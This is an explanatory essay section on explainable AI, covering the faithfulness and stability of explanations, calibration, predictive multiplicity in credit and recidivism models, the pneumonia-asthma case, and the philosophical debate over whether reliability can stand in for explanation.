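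Kim and colleagues built this approach into FAX, their language-model system. FAX splits a draft explanation into separate claims and works out what each implies about the model. If the draft attributes a move in the survival game to a shortage of iron, for instance, FAX can change the amount of iron and run the player again. It removes or rewrites claims that fail and marks untested ones as uncertain. The share of correct predictions reached 46%, compared with 20% for the best alternative. A version that reflected on and rewrote its draft without these tests reached only 18%, so the improvement came from the tests.

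More than half of the predictions were still wrong, and FAX processed over twice as much text as the same system without testing. The evaluator also derives its predictions from each explanation, so the test may be easier for an explanation that makes a few simple claims than for a more ambitious one.

Explanations can also score well for faithfulness without being based on the model they explain, as Kim and colleagues found when they evaluated explanations of models for diabetes, credit and reoffending. A language model that had never queried these models scored 0.74 for faithfulness, while FAX scored 0.70 and random answers would have scored 0.5. The language model's explanations drew on general knowledge, such as what usually predicts reoffending, and the models had learned similar patterns. When the researchers removed the number of prior crimes from the reoffending model's inputs and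 retrained it, the language model's score on that task fell from 0.78 to 0.54. Its explanations had described how a sensible model would make predictions, so they appeared faithful only when the actual model worked the same way.

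## Reliability of the model and of its explanation

People who ask for reliable explainable AI may mean that a model should predict dependably, or that its explanations should not change without good reason. A model can have either kind of reliability without the other. For example, a lender's model might predict defaults well while the explanation software gives a different main reason each time it is run on the same loan application. A model might also predict defaults badly but have stable explanations.

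### Accuracy on the cases a model meets

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk model called RisCanvi since 2009, and judges consider its assessments when they decide on parole. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) compared its predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019 with whether they went back to prison for a new crime within five years. RisCanvi was right about 71.5% of them. But about 71% of the group did not reoffend, so predicting that no one would reoffend would have been almost as accurate. RisCanvi missed 84.3% of the people who did reoffend.

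A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that the model classified correctly:

balanced accuracy = (15.7% + 94.8%) / 2 ≈ 55.3%

Tossing a coin would score 50%.

### Calibration

A lender that treats a score as a probability also needs the model to be calibrated. About 30% of the applicants given a risk of 0.30 should default. A model can rank applicants perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If a programming error halved every score in the loan example, the order of the applicants would stay the same, but the highest score would be 0.45 and the lender would refuse nobody.

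The usual measure groups cases by score, compares the predicted risk with the actual default rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. With 100 invented applicants it works like this:

| Applicants | Predicted risk | Defaults | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

calibration error = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07

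Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model assigned the defaulter the higher risk about 95% of the time. Yet its calibration error was 0.117, more than twice the limit of 0.05 they had set. They attribute this partly to a training method that improves the ranking of rare defaults by distorting the probabilities. A lender can usually correct this easily by adjusting the scores against cases held back from training, but Pratama and Tseng had not done so.

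The same model was also sensitive to small errors in its inputs. Altering the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted risk by 7.8 percentage points on average and by as much as 33. Applicants report many of these inputs themselves, so someone who rounded their income could end up on the other side of the cut-off.

### Subgroups and changing populations

Averages can hide poor performance for a subgroup because a small group has little effect on the total. If a model is 95% accurate for nine-tenths of applicants and 60% accurate for the rest, its overall accuracy is still 91.5%. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If 100 applicants all score 0.30 and 30 of them default, the model looks perfectly calibrated. But if 10 of the 50 salaried applicants default and 20 of the 50 self-employed applicants do, the true rates are 20% and 40%, so the score is too high for the first group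 and too low for the second. In the Catalan data, the share of reoffenders that RisCanvi missed differed by up to 15 percentage points between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

Performance can also fall when a model is given cases unlike those it was trained on. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) gives the example of a system that recognises people's activities from two motion sensors. If one sensor switches off to save power, accuracy can drop drastically, even though the model has not changed.

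Singh and Castillo's attempt to replace RisCanvi shows how a changing population affects a model. They trained two new models, a large collection of decision trees and a simple points score, on people released between 2010 and 2018, and tested them on people released in 2019.

| | Balanced accuracy, training data | Balanced accuracy, 2019 | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, training data | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, 2019 |
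|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 78.1% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 46.6% |
| Points score | 75.8% | 70.0% | 26.1% | 43.0% |

Some of this fall is normal, since models nearly always do better on the data they learned from. But the populations also differed. Among people released between 2010 and 2014, 44% reoffended, compared with 29% of those released in 2019. It takes five years to confirm that someone has not reoffended, so for releases from 2015 to 2018 the training data could include only known reoffenders. This raised the overall share of reoffenders in the training data to about 55%. Lenders have a similar problem with long loans, because recent borrowers who will repay in full have not yet done so.

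### Explanations that change when the decision does not

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes a model's sensitivity to its input from the sensitivity of the explanation. If a small change in income changes the model's score a lot, the explanation should change too. But an explanation can also change when the score barely does, which is worrying.

An early test came from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They argued that similar cases should get similar explanations, and measured departures from this by

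L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of attributions for case x, and the maximum is taken over all cases x′ close to x. A large value means that a tiny change in the case can greatly change its explanation.

LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a simple linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. In another test, the researchers altered a photograph of a dog almost imperceptibly. The classifier's probability for the breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map looked remarkably different. The formula for measuring this variation uses the worst neighbour, so it overstates how much explanations differ between typical pairs of cases. However, explanations of handwritten digits also changed, sometimes dramatically, when the researchers added random noise.

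A method may even give different explanations of the same case when it is run twice. This can happen with LIME and with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model, because both rely on random samples. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this with a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel explained the predictions for 120 people several times. Between runs, the share of the total attribution that went to age typically moved by 0.44 percentage points with LIME and 0.09 with KernelSHAP. LIME was about five times noisier, although the two methods did not use equal amounts of computation. The top three inputs typically stayed the same with both methods. An organisation can reduce this noise by drawing more samples.

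Patel then kept the model fixed but replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, a routine step in preparing data. With three bands of equal width, for example, the model treated everyone under about 41 as 29. Across the six versions he tried, the model's decision changed for between 0.8% and 5.8% of people. But for between 45% and 94% of people, the decision stayed the same while SHAP's figure for age moved by more than its usual run-to-run noise.

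SHAP's noise was so small that a shift could exceed it and still be trivial. Age's share of the total attribution typically moved by about 0.3 percentage points with ten bands and about 5 with three wide bands. The top three inputs again stayed the same. Patel also points out that the model received a different age, so there was some reason for the explanation to change. An applicant who wants to know the main factors would notice no difference, but an auditor who compares the exact figure for age between two lenders could mistake a difference in data preparation for a difference in how they treat older people.

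The choice of comparison group can have a larger effect. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explain a simulated refusal by dividing the gap between the applicant's score and the scores of people who passed among the factors behind it. The applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The missed payments were the largest factor when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had only just passed. Revolving credit use became the largest factor when the comparison group was people who had passed despite similar payment histories, and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average.

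The applicant and the model were the same both times, and each answer is correct for the comparison it uses. US credit rules do not specify which comparison to use. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official guidance allows comparing an applicant either with people at or slightly above the passing score or with all applicants.

### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They said methods disagreed when they named different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the score. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.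 They did not mind if only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

The researchers then compared six attribution methods on several models. One was a neural network with seven inputs, trained to reproduce the risk ratings of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 inputs, and stronger still on news articles, where each word is an input. But LIME and SHAP mostly agreed on photographs divided into large regions.

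Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, for example, can rank inputs differently and both be right. Measures of faithfulness disagree for a similar reason. Agreement between closely related methods is weak evidence that they are correct.

Practitioners had no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations of the COMPAS model and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons for a choice were that one method was newer or had better theory behind it (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data (23%). Fourteen said they had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no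 answer, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more accurate. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no solution, is therefore based on 12 of these 14 people.

Intuition is a poor guide for detecting bias. One participant saw that an explanation method attributed a prediction only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. Someone who expected earlier offences to matter might have dismissed the explanation as implausible.

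Recent credit studies also show that explanation methods partly disagree. Pratama and Tseng ranked the inputs to their loan model by average importance. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but only one of their top three. Home ownership ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. Pratama and Tseng had planned to average the two methods' scores to get a more dependable explanation, but concluded that averaging conflicting rankings would not produce a consensus. *XALIGN* (2026) reports a conflict between two versions of SHAP. On another credit dataset, both TreeSHAP and LIME showed that being young raised an applicant's score and that several older age bands lowered it. KernelSHAP showed the same effect for the youngest applicants but almost no effect of age elsewhere. *XALIGN* recommends presenting regions where the methods conflict as uncertain instead of choosing a single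 explanation.

All these researchers used explanation methods in good faith, but organisations can manipulate these methods to hide that a model uses a protected trait, such as race.

### Equally accurate models that treat people differently

Even if a lender settles on one explanation method, one comparison group and a large number of samples, many different models may fit its data equally well. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. When these models make different predictions for the same person, researchers call it predictive multiplicity.

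Suppose the lender in the loan example considers a rival formula:

risk = 0.20 × (high debt) + 0.40 × (short job tenure)

With the same cut-off of 0.5, the two formulas agree about every kind of applicant except one.

| Applicant with high debt | Original formula | Rival formula |
|---|---|---|
| In P, long tenure | 0.60, refuse | 0.20, accept |
| In P, short tenure | 0.90, refuse | 0.60, refuse |
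| Outside P, long tenure | 0.25, accept | 0.20, accept |
| Outside P, short tenure | 0.55, refuse | 0.60, refuse |

Suppose the lender's records from before it used a model include ten people of the first kind, five of whom defaulted. The original formula is wrong about the five who repaid, and the rival is wrong about the five who defaulted. The formulas are therefore equally accurate, and the data give no reason to prefer either, but the choice between them determines whether the next such applicant gets a loan.

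The reasons for a decision also differ between the formulas. Both formulas result in a refusal for an applicant in P with high debt and short tenure. Measured from the same baseline as before, the Shapley values for the original formula are 0.425 for debt, 0.30 for tenure and 0.175 for postcode. For the rival they are 0.40 for tenure, 0.20 for debt and zero for postcode, so the main reason changes from debt to tenure.

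*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two measures of how much the predictions of similarly accurate models conflict. Both compare the most accurate model with every alternative whose error rate is at most a small amount ε higher. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if an organisation switched to one of these alternatives. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of them.

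In their illustration, 100 people fall into four groups of 25, and each of four models is wrong about a different group. Every model is 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%, and everyone gets a conflicting prediction from some model, so ambiguity is 100%. This is as bad as discrepancy can be at that accuracy. When two models give different yes-or-no answers, one of them must be wrong, so they cannot disagree more often than their error rates added together:

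discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of the best model) + ε

More accurate models leave less room for conflicting predictions. In data on US defendants assessed with COMPAS, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

Singh and Castillo found less conflict in Catalonia. They collected 78 points-based scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error gaps between groups. Two models chosen at random agreed about 91% of people on average, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%. The models gave very different weights to the same facts, but they mostly made the same mistakes, and the people they disagreed about tended to be close to the threshold. The remaining 30% or so is not directly comparable with the 44% for COMPAS, because Marx and colleagues searched all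 competing models of a certain type for one that would change each person's prediction, while Singh and Castillo counted conflicts only among the models they had found. Singh and Castillo also required that a worse record never lower anyone's predicted risk, which rules out some odd models.

Chance in the training process is enough to produce such differences. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained sets of 100 neural networks that differed only in random choices, such as their starting weights or the order of the training examples. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-best networks than varying the order, but those networks disagreed more about individual cases, so a developer cannot judge the amount of conflict by counting good models. On tabular data, networks that made the same prediction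 also shared the fewest top inputs when their starting weights differed. The networks performed tasks such as recognising digits and clothing, so these results provide little evidence of how large the effect is in lending.

Checking whether models disagree need not require many models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) uses disagreement between good models to measure how far to rely on a prediction about one person. It found that a small set of varied models could closely match the estimates from about two million models.

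A lender could send every disputed case to a human reviewer. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that if a model abstained whenever a rival model disagreed, its abstention rate would equal the ambiguity. At the COMPAS rate, reviewers would have to decide 44% of cases. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, combine several models and send a case to reviewers only when the combined prediction is close or unstable. Compared with checking a single model, this let through far fewer wrong predictions and sent only moderately more cases to reviewers. Their analysis assumes that the reviewers decide correctly, but the experiments on human judgment give reason to doubt this.

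Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In the 2019 data, this policy wrongly flagged 27.8% of non-reoffenders, compared with 43.0% for a typical single points score, but it missed 31.1% of reoffenders, compared with 17.0%. A lender following the same policy would accept any applicant whom at least one equally good model accepts, and would bear the cost of the extra defaults.

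Banerjee and colleagues warn that models can agree and still be wrong. None of these remedies helps when that happens. If the US hospitals had trained a hundred models to predict cost, the models would probably all have rated many sick Black patients as having low needs.

### What "the reason" for a refusal means

A lender's stated reason for refusing an applicant is harder to interpret if an equally accurate model would have accepted them. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this situation. The applicant may have grounds to question the decision even if the lender describes its model accurately.

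The applicant in P with high debt and a long-held job can ask two questions. The first is what in the lender's formula produced the refusal, and the answer is high debt combined with the postcode. The rival formula does not make this answer false, because the lender did not use it. US law requires this kind of reason. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the reasons in a refusal notice must relate to factors the lender's system actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one.

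The other question is whether the evidence about the applicant justified a refusal. The evidence left this open, and the lender's choice of formula decided the outcome. Most people would read "high debt and your address" as an answer to this second question and conclude that the data had shown them to be a bad risk. Marx and colleagues recommend reporting that competing models conflict, partly so that an explanation doesn't make a decision look better founded than it is.

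A disputed refusal is not necessarily arbitrary. A lender has to set a cut-off somewhere, and any cut-off treats people just above and just below it differently. In Catalonia, most disputes concerned people near the threshold, about whom a careful human might also have hesitated. A lender can reasonably use one of several good models if it has a defensible reason for choosing it. In the loan example, an obvious reason to choose the rival formula is that it is just as accurate and does not use the postcode.

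When good models agree on a refusal, the lender has a stronger case for the decision but not necessarily for the reason it gives. For example, both formulas refuse the applicant in P with high debt and short tenure. Staying longer in the job would be enough to get the loan under the rival formula, but under the original the applicant would still score 0.60 and be refused.

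## How the three requirements depend on one another

A loan officer who reads that the model refused an applicant because of high debt, and then follows the model, makes a chain of inferences:

1. The explanation gives high debt as the reason, so the model used high debt. This holds only if the explanation is faithful.
2. The model used debt here, so it will use debt for the next applicant like this one. This needs explanation reliability. If the software might give another reason on a second run, or for a near-identical applicant, the officer learns little about the next case.
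3. High debt is a good reason to refuse a loan, so the officer should follow the model. This needs agreement about which reasons are acceptable, and it needs a reliable model, because a sensible reason can still lead to a wrong prediction.

Each of the three requirements can fail while the other two hold, as the rival formula from the previous section illustrates. It adds 0.20 for high debt and 0.40 for short job tenure, and anyone who scores above 0.5 is refused.

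| What fails | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The software gives "low income" as the reason for every refusal, but the formula does not use income. | An applicant gets a pay rise, applies again and receives the same refusal. |
| Explanation reliability | The software picks its baseline at random. Compared with a person who has low debt and long tenure, tenure gets 0.40 and debt 0.20. Compared with one who has low debt and short tenure, debt gets 0.20 and tenure nothing. | Two identical applicants receive different main reasons, each correct for its baseline. |
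| Model reliability | A recession causes defaults among people with long-held jobs, whom the formula still scores as low risks. | The officer reads true and sensible reasons and approves loans that default. |
| Agreement on reasons | The lender uses the original formula with the postcode term, and living in P does predict default. | The officer reads an accurate explanation of an accurate model and objects to using it. |

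The officer can object to the postcode after reading a single explanation, but this depends on faithfulness, since the officer can't object to a reason the explanation leaves out. To notice the other failures, someone has to query the model, rerun the software or wait for borrowers to default.

An explanation can also be faithful and easy to follow but irrelevant to what the user wants to know. Jacovi and Miller point out that the right level of detail depends on the user's expectations. Someone who only wants to be sure that a text classifier ignores the number of commas does not need an explanation of the rest of its calculation.

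### Stable, erratic and biased models

Software that printed "high debt" for every application to every lender would get a perfect score of 0 on Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure of instability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the case. But it would print the same words if the lender replaced its formula with a coin toss, so the officer would learn nothing about the model from it. The random-pixel method that Binder and colleagues tested has the opposite fault, because its output changes when the model changes, but also when the model and the case stay the same.

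Suppose a lender's model uses only debt when an applicant's income is an even number of pounds, and only job tenure when it is odd. Two applicants with high debt and short tenure earn £30,000 and £30,001. Both score 0.60 and are refused, but debt contributes the whole score for the first and tenure for the second. A faithful explanation has to give them different reasons. Software that averaged over neighbouring cases would assign 0.30 to each input for both applicants, which would be stable but wrong for both.

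The same conflict arises for any model whose reasons change abruptly. Let r(x) be the shares that the inputs really had in case x, and e(x) the shares in the explanation. For any two cases,

‖r(x) − r(x′)‖ ≤ ‖r(x) − e(x)‖ + ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ + ‖e(x′) − r(x′)‖

The middle term on the right is the change in the explanation, and the terms on either side are the explanation's errors. If the explanation does not change, its errors must add up to at least the distance between the true reasons. In the example, the differences for each input add up to a distance of 1.2, and the averaged explanation is off by 0.6 for each applicant. A lender can therefore have explanations that are both faithful and stable only if its model is stable too.

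When similar applicants get different explanations, the cause may be the model or the explanation software. Running the software several times on one application helps show which. A model with fixed weights gives that application the same score every time, so any variation in the explanations comes from the software.

Faithfulness can also conflict with the wish to increase trust. Suppose that many officers object to the postcode term when they see it, and that they follow the two formulas at these invented rates:

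| | Follow the rival formula | Follow the postcode formula | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanations | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |
| Explanations that omit the postcode | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

A lender that judged the software by average trust would choose the version that omits the postcode, but the gap, Jacovi and Miller's test of warranted trust, favours the faithful version. Real users may react less than these officers do. In the trial with 457 clinicians, explanations recovered little of the accuracy lost by following a biased model.

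### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for people at low risk, safer. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, a network gave the higher risk to the one who died in 86% of cases, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs. The project also tried a less accurate method that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

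The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The records therefore showed

P(death | asthma, usual care)

but a doctor who is deciding whether to admit someone needs

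P(death | asthma, no hospital care)

Under usual care, 11 in 100 pneumonia patients die. Suppose, for illustration, that among those with asthma, 5 in 100 die under usual care and 20 in 100 would die at home. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk is then perfectly calibrated, but a hospital that used it for admissions would send home people who needed intensive care.

Testing the model on other patients from the same records could not reveal the problem. Those patients had received the same kind of care, so the ones with asthma had also survived more often. A model that treated asthma as protective would therefore score better on this test than one that did not.

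The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because there might be similar patterns nobody had noticed. For instance, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend outpatient care for them. The project chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct the weight by hand.

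Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each of 46 inputs and a joint term for each of ten pairs:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The log-odds are a rescaled probability, β₀ is a constant, and a doctor can view each f as a graph or heat map. This model ranked the test patients slightly better than the two black-box methods in the comparison. Its graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, but an expert could redraw the graph or set it to zero.

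The graphs also showed a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had not recognised either pattern, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these too. The heart-rate graph led them to notice that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as 0.

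In the asthma case, the model's reasons conflicted with medical judgment. The explanation was faithful because it was the model's own calculation, and the model predicted deaths under usual care well. Someone with medical knowledge still had to recognize that the asthma term was unacceptable for deciding whom to admit.

People who read a model notice only the patterns that seem odd to them. If intensive care had been less effective and 14 in 100 asthma patients had died, the graph would have shown asthma raising the risk a little, as a doctor would expect. The model would still have badly understated the risk for asthma patients at home, where 20 in 100 would die. Caruana and colleagues also warn that their graphs show correlations, and that some graphs would change if developers added or removed inputs.

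### The argument that reliability is enough

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London drew a different lesson from the pneumonia case. He argued that the model was right about patients who receive standard care, and that it would be a mistake to use it to answer another question. His remedy is to state what each model is for, test it on that task and discourage other uses, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Caruana agrees that the use matters. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), he calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

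London argues more broadly that medicine already relies on much that nobody can explain. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes his example of lithium, which doctors have used to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain why it works. They also prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false.

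London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models harms patients if those models miss more disease. Critics of the demand for explanation have called this preference a "lethal prejudice", but Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) dispute that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

Durán and Formanek developed a theory of knowledge that supports London's position in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), an article about computer simulations. They adapted the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if a bad machine had made today's by luck. For computer programs, the claim becomes

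P(next result is right | reliable program) > P(next result is right | unreliable program that was right by luck)

Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, so Durán and Formanek look for evidence of reliability outside it. They name four sources:

- comparing results with known solutions and real measurements;
- checking whether results depend on arbitrary details of the model;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
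- expert judgment, which they consider weak on its own.

Durán and Formanek call this view computational reliabilism. It requires evidence that the sources themselves are reliable, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied reliabilism to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They argue that hospital staff are justified in believing the chemotherapy dose a black box calculates if the system is usually right. They also object that explanation software is itself opaque, so doctors need a reason to believe its explanations. This is a good objection to untested explanations, but by the reliabilists' own standard, a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque explanation method if tests show that it usually describes the model correctly. Researchers can run such tests by changing the inputs and querying the model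 again.

Durán and Jongsma think that even a reliable algorithm does not determine what doctors should do. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction, so they have to settle their disagreement by weighing the risks.

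### What validation can miss

A model that passes its tests may become unreliable later. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical cancer model that has learned that patients who live near a toxic factory tend to have severe disease. When a scan is unclear, the model correctly uses the patient's postcode. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears. The model may then overstate how serious these patients' cancers are, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm.

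Unnecessary operations of this kind are hard to recognise, and Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials can reveal them. A faithful explanation might give an earlier warning, because a local doctor who sees the postcode among the reasons may know that the factory has closed. Véliz and colleagues add that the comparison with aspirin is imperfect, because aspirin's mechanism stays the same while many algorithms change as they receive new data. London asks hospitals to keep auditing models after adopting them, which would detect some of these changes but not necessarily the overtreatment.

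In the pneumonia case, validating the model for admissions would have been dangerous, because a hospital would have had to follow its advice and treat some people with asthma as outpatients. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to alter patients' care to collect better data. Because the rule was readable, the researchers could see the problem before a trial put anyone at risk. As London could reply, they already knew the records reflected treatment, which was reason enough not to use the model for admissions. But that reason applies to every patient in the records, whereas the rule identified a particular group that the model would endanger.

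The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that one grave mistake, such as identifying the wrong person as a criminal suspect, can undermine a system's claim to reliability even if its error rate hardly changes. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such mistakes arise when the evidence for reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. Evidence about a face-recognition system becomes inadequate when people start wearing masks. A classifier that supposedly recognised criminals from their faces had the wrong kind of evidence, an accuracy of about 95% with no theory of criminality behind it. NarxCare, which assesses patients' use of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman as a drug user because the records listed her pets' prescriptions under her name, and its developers had no check for this.

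Durán suggests rerunning a system after a serious error. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic, and the evidence for reliability needs revision. But rerunning NarxCare would not have revealed that the pets' prescriptions raised the patient's score. That requires an explanation of which records affected the score. Explaining one decision can therefore uncover a gap in the evidence that the whole system is reliable.

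Véliz and colleagues also worry that a black box may conceal value judgments. A recommendation for chemotherapy might assume that the patient cares more about living longer than about avoiding pain, and neither doctor nor patient could tell. Durán and Jongsma blame this problem on a lack of choice. They want systems to rank several suitable treatments, and doctors or the system to add the risks and side effects. That would address much of the worry, provided developers also state what the ranking is meant to maximise. A patient can use that information without knowing how the model calculated the ranking.

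Better accuracy does not answer the objection that organisations owe some people reasons for their decisions. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* accepts that opacity is no special problem for AI if only medical outcomes matter. But medical decisions also allocate resources, and people disadvantaged by a machine's output have grounds for wanting to trace the reasons behind it. The bank employee's duty to give loan applicants reasons, which Brand and Nannini describe, also holds however accurate the model is.

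Durán and Jongsma respond to a related worry about responsibility by noting that doctors can answer for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding them. The comparison is convincing when a model, like a scanner, informs a doctor about a patient's body, but weaker when its score determines which of two patients gets a bed.

### Where each side is stronger

Validated reliability is a better basis for a decision than an explanation when people can check the model's output independently and everyone affected wants the same result. If a model detects tumours and a biopsy will confirm each finding, few patients would accept more missed tumours in exchange for an explanation of which pixels mattered. The experiment with 35 neurosurgeons fits this view, since the model's prediction significantly improved their accuracy and the explanation added no significant further gain.

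Reasons for a decision matter more when the decision removes the evidence that would test it. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a hospital that admits every asthma patient never learns how they would have done at home. A long record of success does not include these cases. Reasons also matter more when people compete for something, because a model can predict accurately on average and still rely on facts that should not count against a particular person.

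Recent responses in medicine mostly reject an all-or-nothing answer. Blackman's 2025 review of the debate, published in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* (2025) argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The experiments on wrong advice give only mixed support to the claim about accuracy. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) identifies a gap between philosophical standards for explanations and what current methods provide in healthcare.

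Afroogh and colleagues put more weight on reliability. They propose that qualified experts verify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the system on that basis instead of trying to explain it afterwards. Certification would suit the tumour model well. It would be less useful to a loan applicant with someone else's debt on file, because a certificate describes the system's general performance and the applicant needs to know which record to correct.

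## Using an interpretable model instead of explaining a black box

People who argue about whether a reliable black box needs explaining usually assume that the most accurate model is a black box. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her argument runs:

1. If an explanation matched a black box in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere.
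2. In a high-stakes decision, people need to know whether the explanation is wrong in the case in front of them, and they can't.
3. When the data are structured, with meaningful columns such as age or debt, an interpretable model is often as accurate as a black box.
4. So organisations should use the interpretable model.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A judge who reads it cannot tell whether the defendant's case is among the 10% where the two disagree. Someone with access to both could compare their outputs for that defendant, but matching outputs would not show that the black box had used the same inputs as the explanation.

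The first premise applies to explanations that imitate the whole model, but a narrower explanation can be completely true. In the loan example, "you would have got the loan at an address outside P" is correct, though it reveals much less than the full formula would. Rudin objects that partial explanations leave out too much. She shows two saliency maps of one photograph that highlight almost the same pixels, although one is for the answer "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". This is a fair criticism of saliency maps but not of every narrow claim, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise. If an equally accurate interpretable model exists, there is little reason to risk a wrong or incomplete explanation.

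Rudin's experience supports that premise. When she helped to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and correcting the data brought larger gains. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between black boxes and interpretable models on FICO's data.

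### What is secret about COMPAS

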